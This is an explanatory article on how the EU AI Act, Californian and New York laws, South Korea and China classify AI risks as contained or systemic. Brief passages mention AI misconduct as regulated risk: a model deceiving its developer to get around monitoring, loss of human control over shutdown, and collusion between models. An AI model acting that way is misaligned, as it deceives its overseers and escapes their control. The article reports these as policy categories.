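# How legal regimes classify AI risks as contained or systemic, and how growing capabilities change the classification

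## What the law is sorting, and what follows from the result

Governments that regulate artificial intelligence (AI) mostly do so by risk. Legislators define risk classes, a company or a regulator places a product in one of them, and the class determines what the company must do. It may have to do nothing, run safety tests and report to the authorities, or withdraw the product from the market. The broadest such law is the European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended it in July 2026, after companies found compliance more burdensome than expected. California and New York have narrower laws, which cover only the developers of the most powerful models.

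*Article 3*, the European Commission's online text of the Act's definitions, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The Act gives no formula for combining the two, and a formula would settle little. A one-in-ten chance of hurting ten people and a one-in-a-million chance of hurting a million people both come to one expected victim, but few regulators would treat them alike. Ten people can complain, a court can compensate them and the company can fix its product, while a million victims at once may overwhelm the courts, hospitals and insurers that normally deal with accidents.

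A contained risk is one whose harm should stay within one use, place or group, and which someone can correct. For example, an employer might sort CVs with software that marks down anyone with a gap in their work history. This harms good applicants, who lose interviews, but the damage is limited to that employer's hiring, and the employer can review the rejected CVs. A systemic risk is one whose harm could spread far beyond where it began. For example, a widely available AI model could guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus. A single misuse would be enough to cause such harm, and fixing the model afterwards would not stop the virus from spreading.

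"Contained" is a descriptive label that statutes don't use. The AI Act classes the CV sorter as "high-risk", which confuses newcomers because the name sounds like the top of the scale. "Contained" also describes an expectation, which can turn out wrong. If half the employers in a country bought the same CV sorter, the same flaw would shut the same people out of much of the labour market. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) describes how local risks become systemic in this way when hundreds of applications rest on one leading model, so that its biases appear in hiring, lending and content moderation at the same time.

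### A term borrowed from banking

Systemic risk was first a banking term. Kaufman and Scott (2003), in *What Is Systemic Risk, and Do Bank Regulators Retard or Contribute to It?*, defined it as the probability that a whole system breaks down, rather than just one part of it. They also found economists using the term for three different things. Some meant a shock big enough to hit nearly every bank at once. Some meant a chain reaction, in which Bank A defaults on Bank B, Bank B loses more than its capital and defaults on Bank C, and so on. Others meant a scare, in which one bank fails and depositors pull their money out of every bank that looks similar, even if it had no dealings with the failed one.

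People can check for a chain reaction, because it continues only while each loss exceeds the next bank's capital. When Continental Illinois, the seventh biggest bank in the United States, failed in 1984, the failure looked systemic because nearly 2,300 other banks had deposits with it or had lent it money. The federal deposit insurer protected every creditor. Kaufman and Scott report that, according to congressional staff, without that protection a loss of sixty cents on the dollar, more than ten times the actual loss, would have caused 27 banks to fail, while a loss of ten cents would have caused no failures.

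Hacker and colleagues credit the legal scholar Steven Schwarcz with the best-known wording of the chain idea, a series of successive losses along a chain of institutions or markets, but Kaufman had published nearly the same words in 1995. In *Systemic Risk* (2008), Schwarcz shifted attention from banks to financial markets and gave a reason for legal intervention. He called systemic risk a type of tragedy of the commons because, without regulation, market participants have too little incentive to limit risks that endanger others. The same reasoning applies to AI developers with little change.

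The EU's 2010 regulation on the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU's watchdog for financial stability, defined systemic risk as a risk of disruption in the financial system that could have serious negative consequences for the internal market and the real economy (quoted in Carey, 2025, *Regulating Uncertainty*). The idea that systemic risk is hard to reverse was also in use by then. One of the two definitions in the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Defining Systemic Risk* (2009) describes a system that tips into a much worse state and stays there because feedback keeps reinforcing it.

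The term was then adopted in technology law. The EU's Digital Services Act applies it to very large online platforms and search engines, and lists kinds of risk without defining the term. The AI Act defines it as a risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale along the value chain (the businesses that build on a model and sell the results). Two parts of the financial idea carried over, the passage of harm from one firm to the next and the concern for the internal market.

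Financial definitions of systemic risk name a system and place the danger in the links between its members, while the AI Act places the danger in one component, the model. Hacker and colleagues object that this contradicts decades of research in finance, where interactions mattered more than the properties of any single part. Carey objects that financial systemic risk comes from inside the financial system and has caused well-documented crises, while much of the risk from AI arises from interactions between models and society, and remains speculative and diffuse. Systemic risk is also harder to measure for AI. Nobody can run the Continental Illinois calculation on a language model, because there is no agreed equivalent of a bank's capital to compare with the loss.

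Part of this change is defensible. One capable model could be enough to start a viral outbreak, which would spread through people rather than through loans between firms, so the model's capability is a sensible measure of that risk. Capability is a poor measure for a CV sorter that half a country uses, because the danger comes from how many employers depend on it, and the model may be old and mediocre.

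### What a law can classify

Legislators have assigned risk classes to five kinds of object: uses, systems, models, developers and incidents.

Classifying a use means looking at what the AI is for. The European Commission gives the example of biometrics in its questions and answers on the Act. Software that checks one face to unlock a phone carries no special duties, while software that picks a face out of a crowd is high-risk, even though the technique may be much the same. The Act also bars police from running the high-risk kind live in public places, with narrow exceptions.

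A model is the trained component, a very large set of numbers that turns an input into an output. A system, which is what a person actually uses, combines a model with the interface, instructions and data connections that put it to work. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that runs on OpenAI's GPT models. The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The only kind of model it defines is the general-purpose AI model, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and which other companies can build into their own products.

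The distinction matters because one product can involve both classifications. Suppose one company trains a general-purpose model, a second builds a CV-screening tool on it, and a bank hires with the tool. Under the Act, the first company is the model's provider, the second is a downstream provider and the bank is a deployer. The model may carry systemic risk while the tool is a high-risk system, and neither classification determines the other. Carey argues that a system that brings a model's systemic risk into use may escape meaningful oversight if its purpose is not on the high-risk list. The model's provider must also assess risks that come from the model's use, which narrows this gap, but the provider may know little about what its customers have built.

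California and New York classify developers. Two companies that train equally powerful models may have different duties, because the fuller set falls on the one with the larger revenue. The laws also classify incidents after they occur. Under the AI Act, a malfunction that leads to one death is enough to count as a "serious incident". California's "critical safety incident" includes some events that injure no one, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk.

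### The classes and what they cost

The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk for AI systems: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. The Act sorts general-purpose models separately, into two classes. The key term in the American laws is "catastrophic risk", which means, in brief, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

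| Class | Object | Example | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practice (EU) | A use | Social scoring; from December 2026, "nudification" apps | A ban |
| High-risk AI system (EU) | A system, by its use | CV sorting, credit scoring | Assessment before sale, registration, human oversight |
| Limited risk (EU) | A system | Chatbots, deepfakes | Transparency about the use of AI |
| Minimal risk (EU) | A system | Most AI software | No added duties |
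| General-purpose AI model (EU) | A model | A model that other firms build into products | Technical documentation, copyright policy, summary of training content |
| General-purpose AI model with systemic risk (EU) | A model | The most advanced models | The duties in the row above, plus evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reporting and security |
| Large frontier developer (California, New York) | A developer, by its models and revenue | The biggest AI companies | Published safety framework, reports on new models and incidents |

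The law sorts AI systems into risk tiers, but it classifies a general-purpose model only as carrying systemic risk or not. Carey argues that this all-or-nothing rule abandons the proportionality that risk-based law is supposed to provide. The provider of a model that only just qualifies has the same duties as the provider of the strongest model on the market.

*Article 55*, reproduced from the Act on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists these duties. The provider must evaluate the model using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave. It must assess and mitigate systemic risks at Union level that arise at any stage from development to use. It must track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It must secure the model and its physical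 infrastructure against intruders. A provider can rely on the EU's Code of Practice of July 2025 to demonstrate compliance. A provider that follows neither an approved code nor a European standard must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means.

Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, an intentional or negligent breach carries a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies above €500 million in turnover, so a company with €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission gained the power to impose these fines on 2 August 2026, along with powers to evaluate models and restrict their access to the market, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

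The systemic-risk class adds duties for providers but does not raise that ceiling, which is the same for every provider of a general-purpose model. Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER XII*, a law firm's copy of the Act's penalty rules, shows the same €15 million or 3% for providers of high-risk systems who breach their obligations. The top band, €35 million or 7%, applies to prohibited practices, including apps that produce fake nude images of individual people. The size of a fine is therefore a poor guide to how far a harm could spread.

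Providers and deployers of high-risk systems also have many duties. According to the European Commission, the provider must assess whether the system conforms to the Act's requirements before selling it, and must repeat the assessment after any substantial modification. The provider must also run a quality management system and register the product in an EU database. The deployer must assign a person to oversee the system, and anyone who receives a decision with legal effects can ask for an explanation. (The Commission proposed a later start for the high-risk rules because the technical standards were not ready.) These duties suit harms that affect people one at a time and can be corrected. The rules for trials under real-world conditions make this assumption explicit by requiring that the outcomes can be reversed or disregarded. Article 55 has no equivalent right to an explanation, which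 would be of little use against a harm such as an epidemic.

California and New York mainly require large frontier developers to disclose information. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires them to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model, send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition of catastrophic risk and imposes most of the same duties. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and a starting date of 1 January 2027.

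Neither state sets how safe a model has to be. Each developer chooses its own thresholds, and the attorney general can sue a developer that breaks its framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation in California. In New York it is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million penalty is 0.005% of revenue, and it would take hundreds of violations to reach the EU's maximum fine of 3%.

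## Classifying a use: systems whose harm is expected to stay local

The AI Act first classifies a system by what it is for, and Article 6 gives two ways for a system to be high-risk. An AI system is high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product that EU safety law already requires an outside body to check before sale. The law firm Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) mentions lifts, toys and vehicles. A system can also be high-risk because of its use under Annex III of the Act, which lists particular uses in eight areas.

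| Area in Annex III | Some of the listed uses |
|---|---|
| Biometrics | Picking a face out of a crowd, recognising emotions |
| Critical infrastructure | Safety components in road traffic and in water, gas, heating and electricity supply |
| Education | Deciding admissions, grading, detecting cheating in exams |
| Employment | Filtering job applications, deciding promotions and dismissals, monitoring workers |
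| Essential services | Deciding who gets public benefits, credit scoring, pricing life and health insurance, sorting emergency calls |
| Law enforcement | Judging the reliability of evidence |
| Migration and borders | Examining asylum and visa applications |
| Justice and democracy | Helping judges interpret the law, influencing how people vote |

Because the list names specific uses, two that look about equally risky can get different treatment. The list includes software that prices health insurance for individuals but not software that prices their car insurance.

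### Who decides what a system is for

The provider initially classifies the system's use. The Act defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use the provider intends, as stated in its instructions, advertising and technical documentation. Misuse falls outside that purpose, even when it is foreseeable. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) confirm that providers classify their own systems and that national authorities supervise them. The guidelines are not binding, and the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded expected a final version by the end of 2026.

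This works well enough for a tool with one purpose. A general chat assistant is harder to classify because it can both write poems and rank CVs. Under the draft guidelines, a system is high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude the high-risk uses. Excluding recruitment in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's advertising shows recruiters using the product.

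The European Commission applies this reading especially where the system's capabilities make a high-risk use feasible and foreseeable. Capability therefore affects even a classification based on use. A chatbot from 2020 could hardly have ranked CVs, so nobody would have foreseen that use, but a current one can do it easily. By continuing to improve a general assistant, a provider may move it into the high-risk class even if Annex III does not change.

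A customer can also change a system's purpose. Suppose the assistant's provider has properly excluded recruitment, but an employer sets the assistant up to rank applicants. Under Article 25, which will apply to the uses in Annex III from December 2027, the employer becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on a provider's duties. The original provider must give the new provider documentation and technical access, unless it clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. The employer in this example would therefore have to meet the full duties without a right to the original provider's help.

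### The exemption and the profiling exception

Some systems with a listed use do so little that the high-risk duties would be excessive. Article 6(3) exempts a system that poses no significant risk of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The exemption covers four kinds of task, which the Act's preamble illustrates:

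- a narrow procedural task, such as finding duplicates among a large number of applications;
- improving the result of work a person has already finished, such as polishing the language of a document;
- detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, such as a teacher's unusual grades, without replacing or influencing the original judgement unless a person properly reviews it;
- preparing for an assessment, such as translating or indexing the files that an official will read.

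The last exemption, for preparatory tasks, could exempt many of the listed uses, since almost any software that advises a human could be called preparatory. The draft guidelines try to prevent this. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, a system doesn't count as preparatory if it produces a specific recommendation or evaluation.

A system with a listed use that profiles people cannot qualify for the exemption and is always high-risk, however small its part in the decision. EU data protection law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work, health, reliability or behaviour. Software that scores people nearly always does this, so the rule removes most of the difficult arguments about how much a system influences a decision.

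A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning before sale, register the system in the EU database and show the assessment to the authorities if they ask. The European Parliament and Council shortened the registration form in 2026 but kept the duty to register. No authority has to approve the exemption in advance, so a wrong self-assessment may stand until an authority asks to see it.

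### The criteria for listing a use

Article 7 allows the Commission to add a use to Annex III, or modify one, by a delegated act, which changes details of an EU law without a new legislative procedure. The use must belong to one of the eight existing areas, and its risk must be at least as great as that of uses already on the list. To judge the risk, the Commission must take eleven criteria into account:

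1. the system's intended purpose;
2. how widely people use it, or are likely to;
3. the nature and amount of the data it processes, especially sensitive personal data;
4. how autonomously it acts, and whether a human can override it;
5. the harm it has already caused, or the serious concerns it has raised, as shown for example in reports to authorities;
6. the potential extent of the harm, in particular its intensity and its ability to affect many people or to fall disproportionately on one group;
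7. how far the people affected depend on the outcome, in particular because they cannot reasonably opt out;
8. any imbalance of power between those people and the organisation using the system, or any vulnerability due to age, status, knowledge or circumstances;
9. how easily someone can correct or reverse the outcome;
10. the size and likelihood of the system's benefits;
11. how far existing EU law already offers effective redress (not counting claims for damages) or prevents the risk.

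To remove a use, the Commission must show that it no longer poses a significant risk and that removing it would not lower the overall level of protection.

The criteria have no weights or numerical thresholds, so the Commission has some discretion in weighing one against another. A use may qualify even though it affects few people, if those people can't refuse it, as with asylum seekers. A use that affects millions may not qualify because each effect is slight.

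The ninth criterion specifies that an outcome that harms someone's health, safety or fundamental rights does not count as easily reversible, whatever technical fix exists. An employer can reopen a discriminatory rejection, but the applicant has still lost months of income, and perhaps the job. Calling the harm from a contained risk correctable therefore mostly means that somebody can repair the system before it harms the next person.

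### Why the design treats harm as local

The high-risk rules depend on being able to stop a system's harm by correcting the system or taking it out of use. For example, a credit-scoring tool can't refuse any more loans once it is switched off. Each provider assesses its own system for its intended purpose. If the system turns out to break the rules, the provider must correct it, disable it, withdraw it from sale or recall it, and a national authority can order this if the provider doesn't.

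When legislators or the Commission decide whether a use belongs on the list, they consider the number of people affected under the second and sixth criteria. That number is not a factor when a provider later classifies a new tool under Article 6, so the provider does not have to count its customers or check whether competitors' tools share the tool's flaws.

A few listed uses fit this design badly. A faulty safety component in an electricity network could black out a region, and a system that sways an election may do damage that recalling it would not undo. Legislators listed these uses because they judged them dangerous, and the systems are subject to the same kind of duties as a tool for marking exams.

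### How the list changes

The European Commission must review Annex III every year. It missed the first deadline, in August 2025 (Bertuzzi, *AI Act’s bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April*, 2026). It published the review in May 2026 as *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* and proposed no change to the list.

The Commission had consulted member states, most of which thought changes were premature. About a fifth of the 547 responses it had received from companies, civil society and others suggested additions. It had also reviewed 3,791 incidents that an OECD database recorded between January 2024 and May 2025. Almost half fell outside the Act or under other EU laws. About 30% deserved a closer look, and a third of those, roughly 380, belonged to the areas in Annex III. Many of these involved uses already on the list, including CV scanning.

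This evidence reveals some harms better than others. The OECD database draws mostly on media coverage, and the Commission acknowledges that the database is incomplete. A deepfake of a politician makes the news, but an applicant who receives a rejection email usually can't tell that software was responsible. A low number of reported incidents is therefore weak evidence that a use is safe, particularly for the hard-to-notice harms to individuals that much of Annex III covers.

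The European Commission marked several uses for monitoring, including tenant screening, debt collection and chatbots that offer mental health support. One member state asked whether the chatbots should be high-risk, and the Commission answered that most would not fit any use now on the high-risk list. If they also fall outside all of the list's eight areas, the Commission can't add them by delegated act, and the Parliament and Council would have to pass new legislation. The Commission's first review of those areas is not due until August 2028.

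Legislators can move faster when they agree. The same report found that the Act's bans did not cover AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent. The Parliament and Council were already negotiating amendments to the Act and included a ban on these systems in the regulation they signed that July.

That regulation, (EU) 2026/1744, mainly narrowed when AI in products counts as high-risk, and left Annex III and Article 7 unchanged. An AI component used only for convenience, efficiency or similar purposes unrelated to safety no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. For example, software that sends a lift to the busiest floor would fall outside the high-risk class, while software that stops the doors from closing on someone would stay in it. The regulation also moved machinery out of the Act's main high-risk regime,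 and the Commission must write matching requirements into the EU's machinery law.

The regulation also postponed the duties for uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The European Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies in 2023 for the technical standards that providers would follow, but they missed two deadlines in 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management.

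### South Korea's "high-impact AI"

South Korea also classifies AI systems by use. Its AI Basic Act and accompanying decree took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. The Act defines high-impact AI as systems that may significantly affect or endanger human life, physical safety or basic rights and that operate in certain areas. These areas include energy, drinking water, healthcare, nuclear facilities, transport, student assessment, and decisions such as hiring and loan screening, according to CSET's English translation of the enacted law, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*.

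The Korean list overlaps heavily with Annex III but is easier to extend. Its last item allows a presidential decree to add any other area with a significant impact on life, safety or basic rights. The Korean government could therefore add mental health chatbots by decree, whereas the European Commission might have to wait for new legislation.

The two laws also treat low-risk systems differently. In the EU, a listed use is high-risk unless the provider can claim the exemption. South Korea's definition requires the possibility of significant harm, so a system in a listed area that poses no such danger falls outside the class. Korean law has no equivalent of the EU's automatic rule on profiling, which leaves more to judgement. Korean providers must assess their systems in advance, as in the EU, but they can also ask the science ministry to confirm the result.

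South Korea has separate safety rules for high-performance AI, and the Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* notes that one system can fall under both these and the high-impact rules. The number of users does not make a system high-impact. However, according to the law firm Littler, foreign companies with at least a million daily users in the country, or with revenue above certain limits, must appoint a local representative.

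Regulating the use is common elsewhere too. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers twenty jurisdictions that have no developer of the most advanced models. Where duties applied, they mostly fell on businesses that buy, deploy or host AI, and seldom on those that build the models.

### A CV-screening tool, from one employer to thousands

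Suppose a small company builds a tool that reads CVs, scores each applicant from 0 to 100 and shows the employer the top fifty. It has one customer. Filtering job applications and evaluating candidates are listed uses, so the tool is high-risk by default. The exemption is unavailable, even though a recruiter makes the final choice, because the tool evaluates people from their personal data, which is profiling. DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* confirms that a hiring tool can be high-risk even if a human makes the final decision.

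Five thousand employers then buy the tool. Its purpose is the same and it still profiles people, so it is still high-risk. It can't move up to the systemic-risk class, which exists only for general-purpose models. If a flaw causes the tool to reject one in fifty qualified applicants, and each employer receives a thousand qualified applications a year, wrongful rejections rise from 20 to 100,000 a year.

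Wider adoption may change who supervises the tool. The EU's AI Office is responsible for AI systems built into very large online platforms, and the European Parliament and Council justified this by the platforms' reach and potential to cause large societal harms. If LinkedIn, which is such a platform, built the tool into its site, the AI Office would take over from national authorities, but the tool would still be classified as high-risk.

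There are good reasons to keep the class fixed. An applicant rejected by a biased tool loses the same job whether the tool has one customer or thousands, and a law that protects individual rights should not make her wait until enough other people have been harmed. A fixed class also lets the company know its duties before its first sale, and the company does not acquire new ones because a rival went bankrupt and customers switched. Since all five thousand employers use the same tool, the company can correct it for all of them at once.

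The argument against classifying such harm as local is that widespread use changes the kind of harm as well as the amount. Suppose an applicant applies to ten employers that use ten unrelated tools, and each tool has a one-in-two chance of wrongly rejecting her. The chance that all ten reject her is one in 1,024. If all ten employers use the same tool with the same settings, it scores her CV the same way every time, and the chance is one in two. The expected number of wrongful rejections is five in both cases, but she is about 500 times as likely to be rejected by all ten employers in the second. An employer that checks only its own hiring could not tell the two situations apart.

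The tool's provider might notice, since it must monitor how its product performs after sale. It would be less likely to notice if the flaw came from a general-purpose model that its competitors also used, as Hacker and colleagues describe. Schwab and colleagues make the related point that every system built on a model inherits the model's capabilities, but no single application fully reveals them.

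The critics are right about the harm, but reclassifying the tool would do little to reduce it. The high-risk class already requires testing and human oversight from the first customer. It has no duty that grows with the number of employers using the tool, such as checking whether the same people are being rejected everywhere. The 2026 amendments adjust some duties to the provider's size by letting smaller companies simplify their paperwork, but a company with thirty staff can screen a large share of a country's job applicants.

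The transitional rules widen the gap. If the company lawfully sells its first copy before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling identical copies after that date without meeting the high-risk requirements, unless it significantly changes the design. Tools intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A company with one private customer in November 2027 could therefore go on to sell the same tool to thousands of private employers without meeting the requirements, while a competitor that launched a month later would have to meet them from its first sale.

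## Judging severity by scale, breadth, reversibility and spread

A general-purpose model has no single use, so legislators could not classify it with a list of uses like Annex III. The same model may draft a wedding speech, rank job applicants and look for security flaws in a bank's network. For these models the EU's test is severity, which has several parts that people often conflate: how badly each victim is harmed, how many victims there are, whether the harm is reversible, and how it spreads. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk sets no numerical threshold for any of them.

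### Three conditions in one definition

Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, significantly affect the Union market, and spread at scale along the value chain.

Article 3(64) of the EU AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. Because this standard compares a model with other models rather than with a fixed level of danger, an older model can stop meeting the definition without becoming any safer.

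A model's impact on the market can come from its reach or from harm to public health, safety or security, fundamental rights, or society in general. A model with a few hundred users could therefore meet this condition if one of them could use it to make a nerve agent, and so could a model that does little harm to any one person but has hundreds of millions of users. The harm need only be "reasonably foreseeable", so regulators can act before anyone is harmed.

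The condition on spread fits a flaw that passes from a model into every product built on it. It fits a man-made virus less well, because a virus spreads through people, not through software suppliers. The wording still makes sense if it refers to the spread of the dangerous capability, since each product built on the model is another place where someone could get help making a virus.

Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, a model is classed as posing systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act's definition of systemic risk adds conditions on market impact and spread. Hacker and colleagues argue that a model must meet the full definition as well, because otherwise providers would face heavy duties even for a model whose near-perfect safeguards keep it from posing the risk. The European Commission's *Guidelines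 on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) leave little room for this argument, because they do not accept safeguards as a reason to remove a model from the class. The European Commission's *General FAQ* even treats a large amount of training compute as a sign that a model could significantly affect the Union market. In practice, then, the conditions on market impact and spread exclude few models, and they matter more later, when the provider decides which risks to assess.

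Article 3(65) of the Act requires systemic risk to be linked to high-impact capabilities in every case. According to the European Commission's *Recital 111*, in the Act's preamble, a model should count as presenting systemic risk if it has either high-impact capabilities or a significant impact on the internal market due to its reach. Under that wording, a widely used model without high-impact capabilities could qualify. Although recitals help courts interpret a law, they cannot override its articles.

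### From a definition to a checklist

The Code of Practice turns the definition into a procedure. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code written for systemic-risk models, a provider must always assess four specified risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, for example if a model makes it much easier for an amateur to build a weapon;
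- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- cyber offence, meaning help with large-scale, sophisticated attacks on computer systems;
- harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of what large populations or powerful decision-makers believe or do.

The provider must also draw up its own list of risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include major accidents, loss of privacy, environmental damage, harm to animal welfare and concentration of power. The provider then decides whether each risk is systemic based on the risk's nature and sources.

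A systemic risk has three essential characteristics, which repeat the conditions in Article 3(65). The Code adds six contributing characteristics:

- the risk grows with the model's capabilities, or first appears at the frontier;
- it grows with the model's reach;
- it can materialise quickly, perhaps faster than anyone can respond;
- it can trigger other systemic risks or a chain reaction;
- it is difficult or impossible to reverse, because repair would take extraordinary effort, resources or time, or because the change is permanent;
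- it is asymmetric, so that a few people or events can cause disproportionate harm.

Harm that compounds quickly can leave little time to respond. A biased model that wrongs a thousand people a day will have wronged 30,000 if nobody notices for a month, but there is still time for complaints and an investigation. A computer worm that doubles the number of infected machines every hour would go from one machine to almost 17 million in a day, if it did not run out of targets, and the damage may be done before anyone finds the cause. Asymmetry, where a few people can harm many, matters because it makes plots harder to detect. Police have many chances to hear about a plot that needs a thousand participants, but may have none if one person can carry it out with a model.

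The Code does not weight the six characteristics or set a minimum number that a risk must have. Its lists of possible risk sources have 37 entries, covering what a model can do, how it tends to behave and the conditions in which people use it. A determined provider could use these lists to support almost any conclusion about a borderline risk.

The provider must always include the four specified risks and define measurable risk tiers for each, based on what the model can do, with at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. For other systemic risks, it may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. A provider that follows the Code releases a model only after finding all of its systemic risks acceptable.

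The provider estimates severity itself and can express the estimate as a word such as "moderate", as a grid of likelihood against impact, or as a range of probabilities and losses in euros. Carey objects that this leaves key decisions about the content of systemic risk to private companies. The AI Office can check their reasoning, because signatories must send it a report before putting a model on the market. Two providers could still grade the same danger differently, and nothing in the Code would show which was right.

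### Severity in human-rights practice and in China

Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which predate the AI Act, the severity of a company's impact depends on its scale, scope and irremediable character. Scale means how serious the harm is, and scope includes how many people it affects. The torture of one prisoner has great scale but little scope, while a leak of everyone's shopping history may have wide scope without being very serious for each person. AI policy documents often use "at scale" to mean that something affects many people, which is closer to what the Guiding Principles call scope.

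The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, has adapted this test to AI. Its *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) bases severity on scale, scope and reversibility, and assessors consider probability alongside it. Scope includes the number of people affected, their vulnerability and how long the effects last. Assessors also consider the setting in which people will use a system, so they could assess the same software differently in a games company and in a prison.

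China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which the country's cybersecurity standards committee published in September 2025, bases its grading on the application scenario, the level of intelligence and the scale of use. An application can therefore move to a higher grade by gaining users as well as by becoming more capable.

| Instrument | What it grades | Criteria | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
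| UN Guiding Principles | A company's impact on human rights | Scale, scope, irremediable character | Expected conduct, not law |
| HUDERIA | An AI system's impact on human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Scale, scope and reversibility, together with probability | Non-binding guidance |
| China's Framework 2.0 | AI applications | Application scenario, level of intelligence, scale of use | Non-binding guidance |
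| EU Code of Practice | Risks from a general-purpose model | Link to high-impact capabilities, market impact and spread, plus six contributing characteristics | Voluntary way to comply with binding law |

The United Nations holds that even small companies can have severe impacts, which call for corresponding measures. Neither it nor the Council of Europe makes severity depend on how advanced a technology is. A crude system that causes ten people to be wrongly jailed would rate high on seriousness and irreversibility, but would fall far short of the EU's systemic-risk class. The human-rights criteria contain little guidance on spread. They suit an assessor who can identify the people a system will affect, and are harder to apply to a failure that spreads from one company or model to another.

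### Harm from one model, several models, platforms and institutions

To fill this gap, Hacker and colleagues drew four dimensions of systemic risk from definitions used in finance, nuclear safety and the study of complex systems. The harm affects a large part of a system. It may be collective, meaning worse than the sum of the individual injuries, and it may be irreversible. It is also complex, because connections between the system's parts produce failures that nobody can fully predict.

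A convincing fake recording may hurt only the person it depicts. But if fakes become common enough, they cause collective harm. Judges and juries will start to doubt genuine recordings too, and people who never appeared in a fake will lose cases they should have won. Counting only the people depicted in fakes would leave out this harm.

The same authors distinguish four levels at which such risks arise. At the single-model level, many products share one model's flaw, as in the earlier example of a biased model behind hundreds of applications.

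At the multi-model level, several models fail together. Suppose several investment firms use models from different companies, all trained on similar data. A misleading news report leads each model to recommend selling the same shares, and the price falls, which leads the models to recommend selling more. An evaluator who tested any one of these models might find only an occasional bad recommendation. Autonomous agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, could also respond directly to one another and make each other's errors worse.

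This level fits the AI Act badly because the Act classifies one model at a time. The Code names collusion, poor coordination and conflict between models as sources of risk, but each provider assesses only the risks from its own model and usually can't test it against competitors' unreleased ones. The AI Office receives reports from every signatory, so it is better placed to notice shared weaknesses. Reports of actual harm may not help it much, because a comparison of the Californian and EU incident rules, cited by Schwab and colleagues, found no mechanism for adding together related incidents that are each too small to report.

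When a company builds a model into a large platform, the platform's design can multiply the harm the model does. Hacker and colleagues give the example of Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. Grok produced sexual images of people without their consent, and X distributed them to its users. Under the Digital Services Act, platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess such risks. The AI Act's preamble presumes that platforms that do so have met the corresponding duties in the AI Act, unless significant risks emerge that the Digital Services Act doesn't cover. Hacker and colleagues accept this only if the platform assesses the model and the recommendation software together, since separate assessments could each miss how the platform multiplies the harm.

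At the level of model and institution, the danger arises when an authority relies on a model. For example, a police force might use software that predicts crime from past arrests. The force sends more officers to the districts the software flags, who make more arrests there, and the new arrests appear to confirm the prediction. Replacing the model would not remove those arrests from the records.

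The framework is more useful for describing how harms spread than for deciding which ones are systemic. Hacker and colleagues apply it to discrimination, AI-generated falsehoods and environmental damage, and classify all three as systemic. They exclude isolated errors, such as ChatGPT falsely linking a Norwegian man to the murder of children, but set no threshold for when such errors become a widespread pattern.

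### What "specific to high-impact capabilities" means

Much of the argument about the EU definition concerns one word, "specific". Hacker and colleagues consider three readings of it.

Under the strictest test, a category of risk is systemic only if it doesn't exist in less advanced models. Almost no category would pass, because older models can also help with cyberattacks or disinformation to some degree.

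On the middle reading, a kind of risk that older models also pose can count as specific to the most advanced models, but its level must be significantly higher in them. Suppose an older model raises an amateur's chance of making a dangerous pathogen to two in a million, while a frontier model raises it to one in a thousand. The frontier model's risk is of the same kind but 500 times greater, so it counts as specific. If an old and a new model both treat 5% of loan applicants unfairly, the risk is not specific to the new one, however many applicants there are.

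On the broadest reading, the risk only has to come from capabilities that the most advanced models have, even if other models share them. The ability to write text would qualify, so bias and falsehoods could count as systemic risks.

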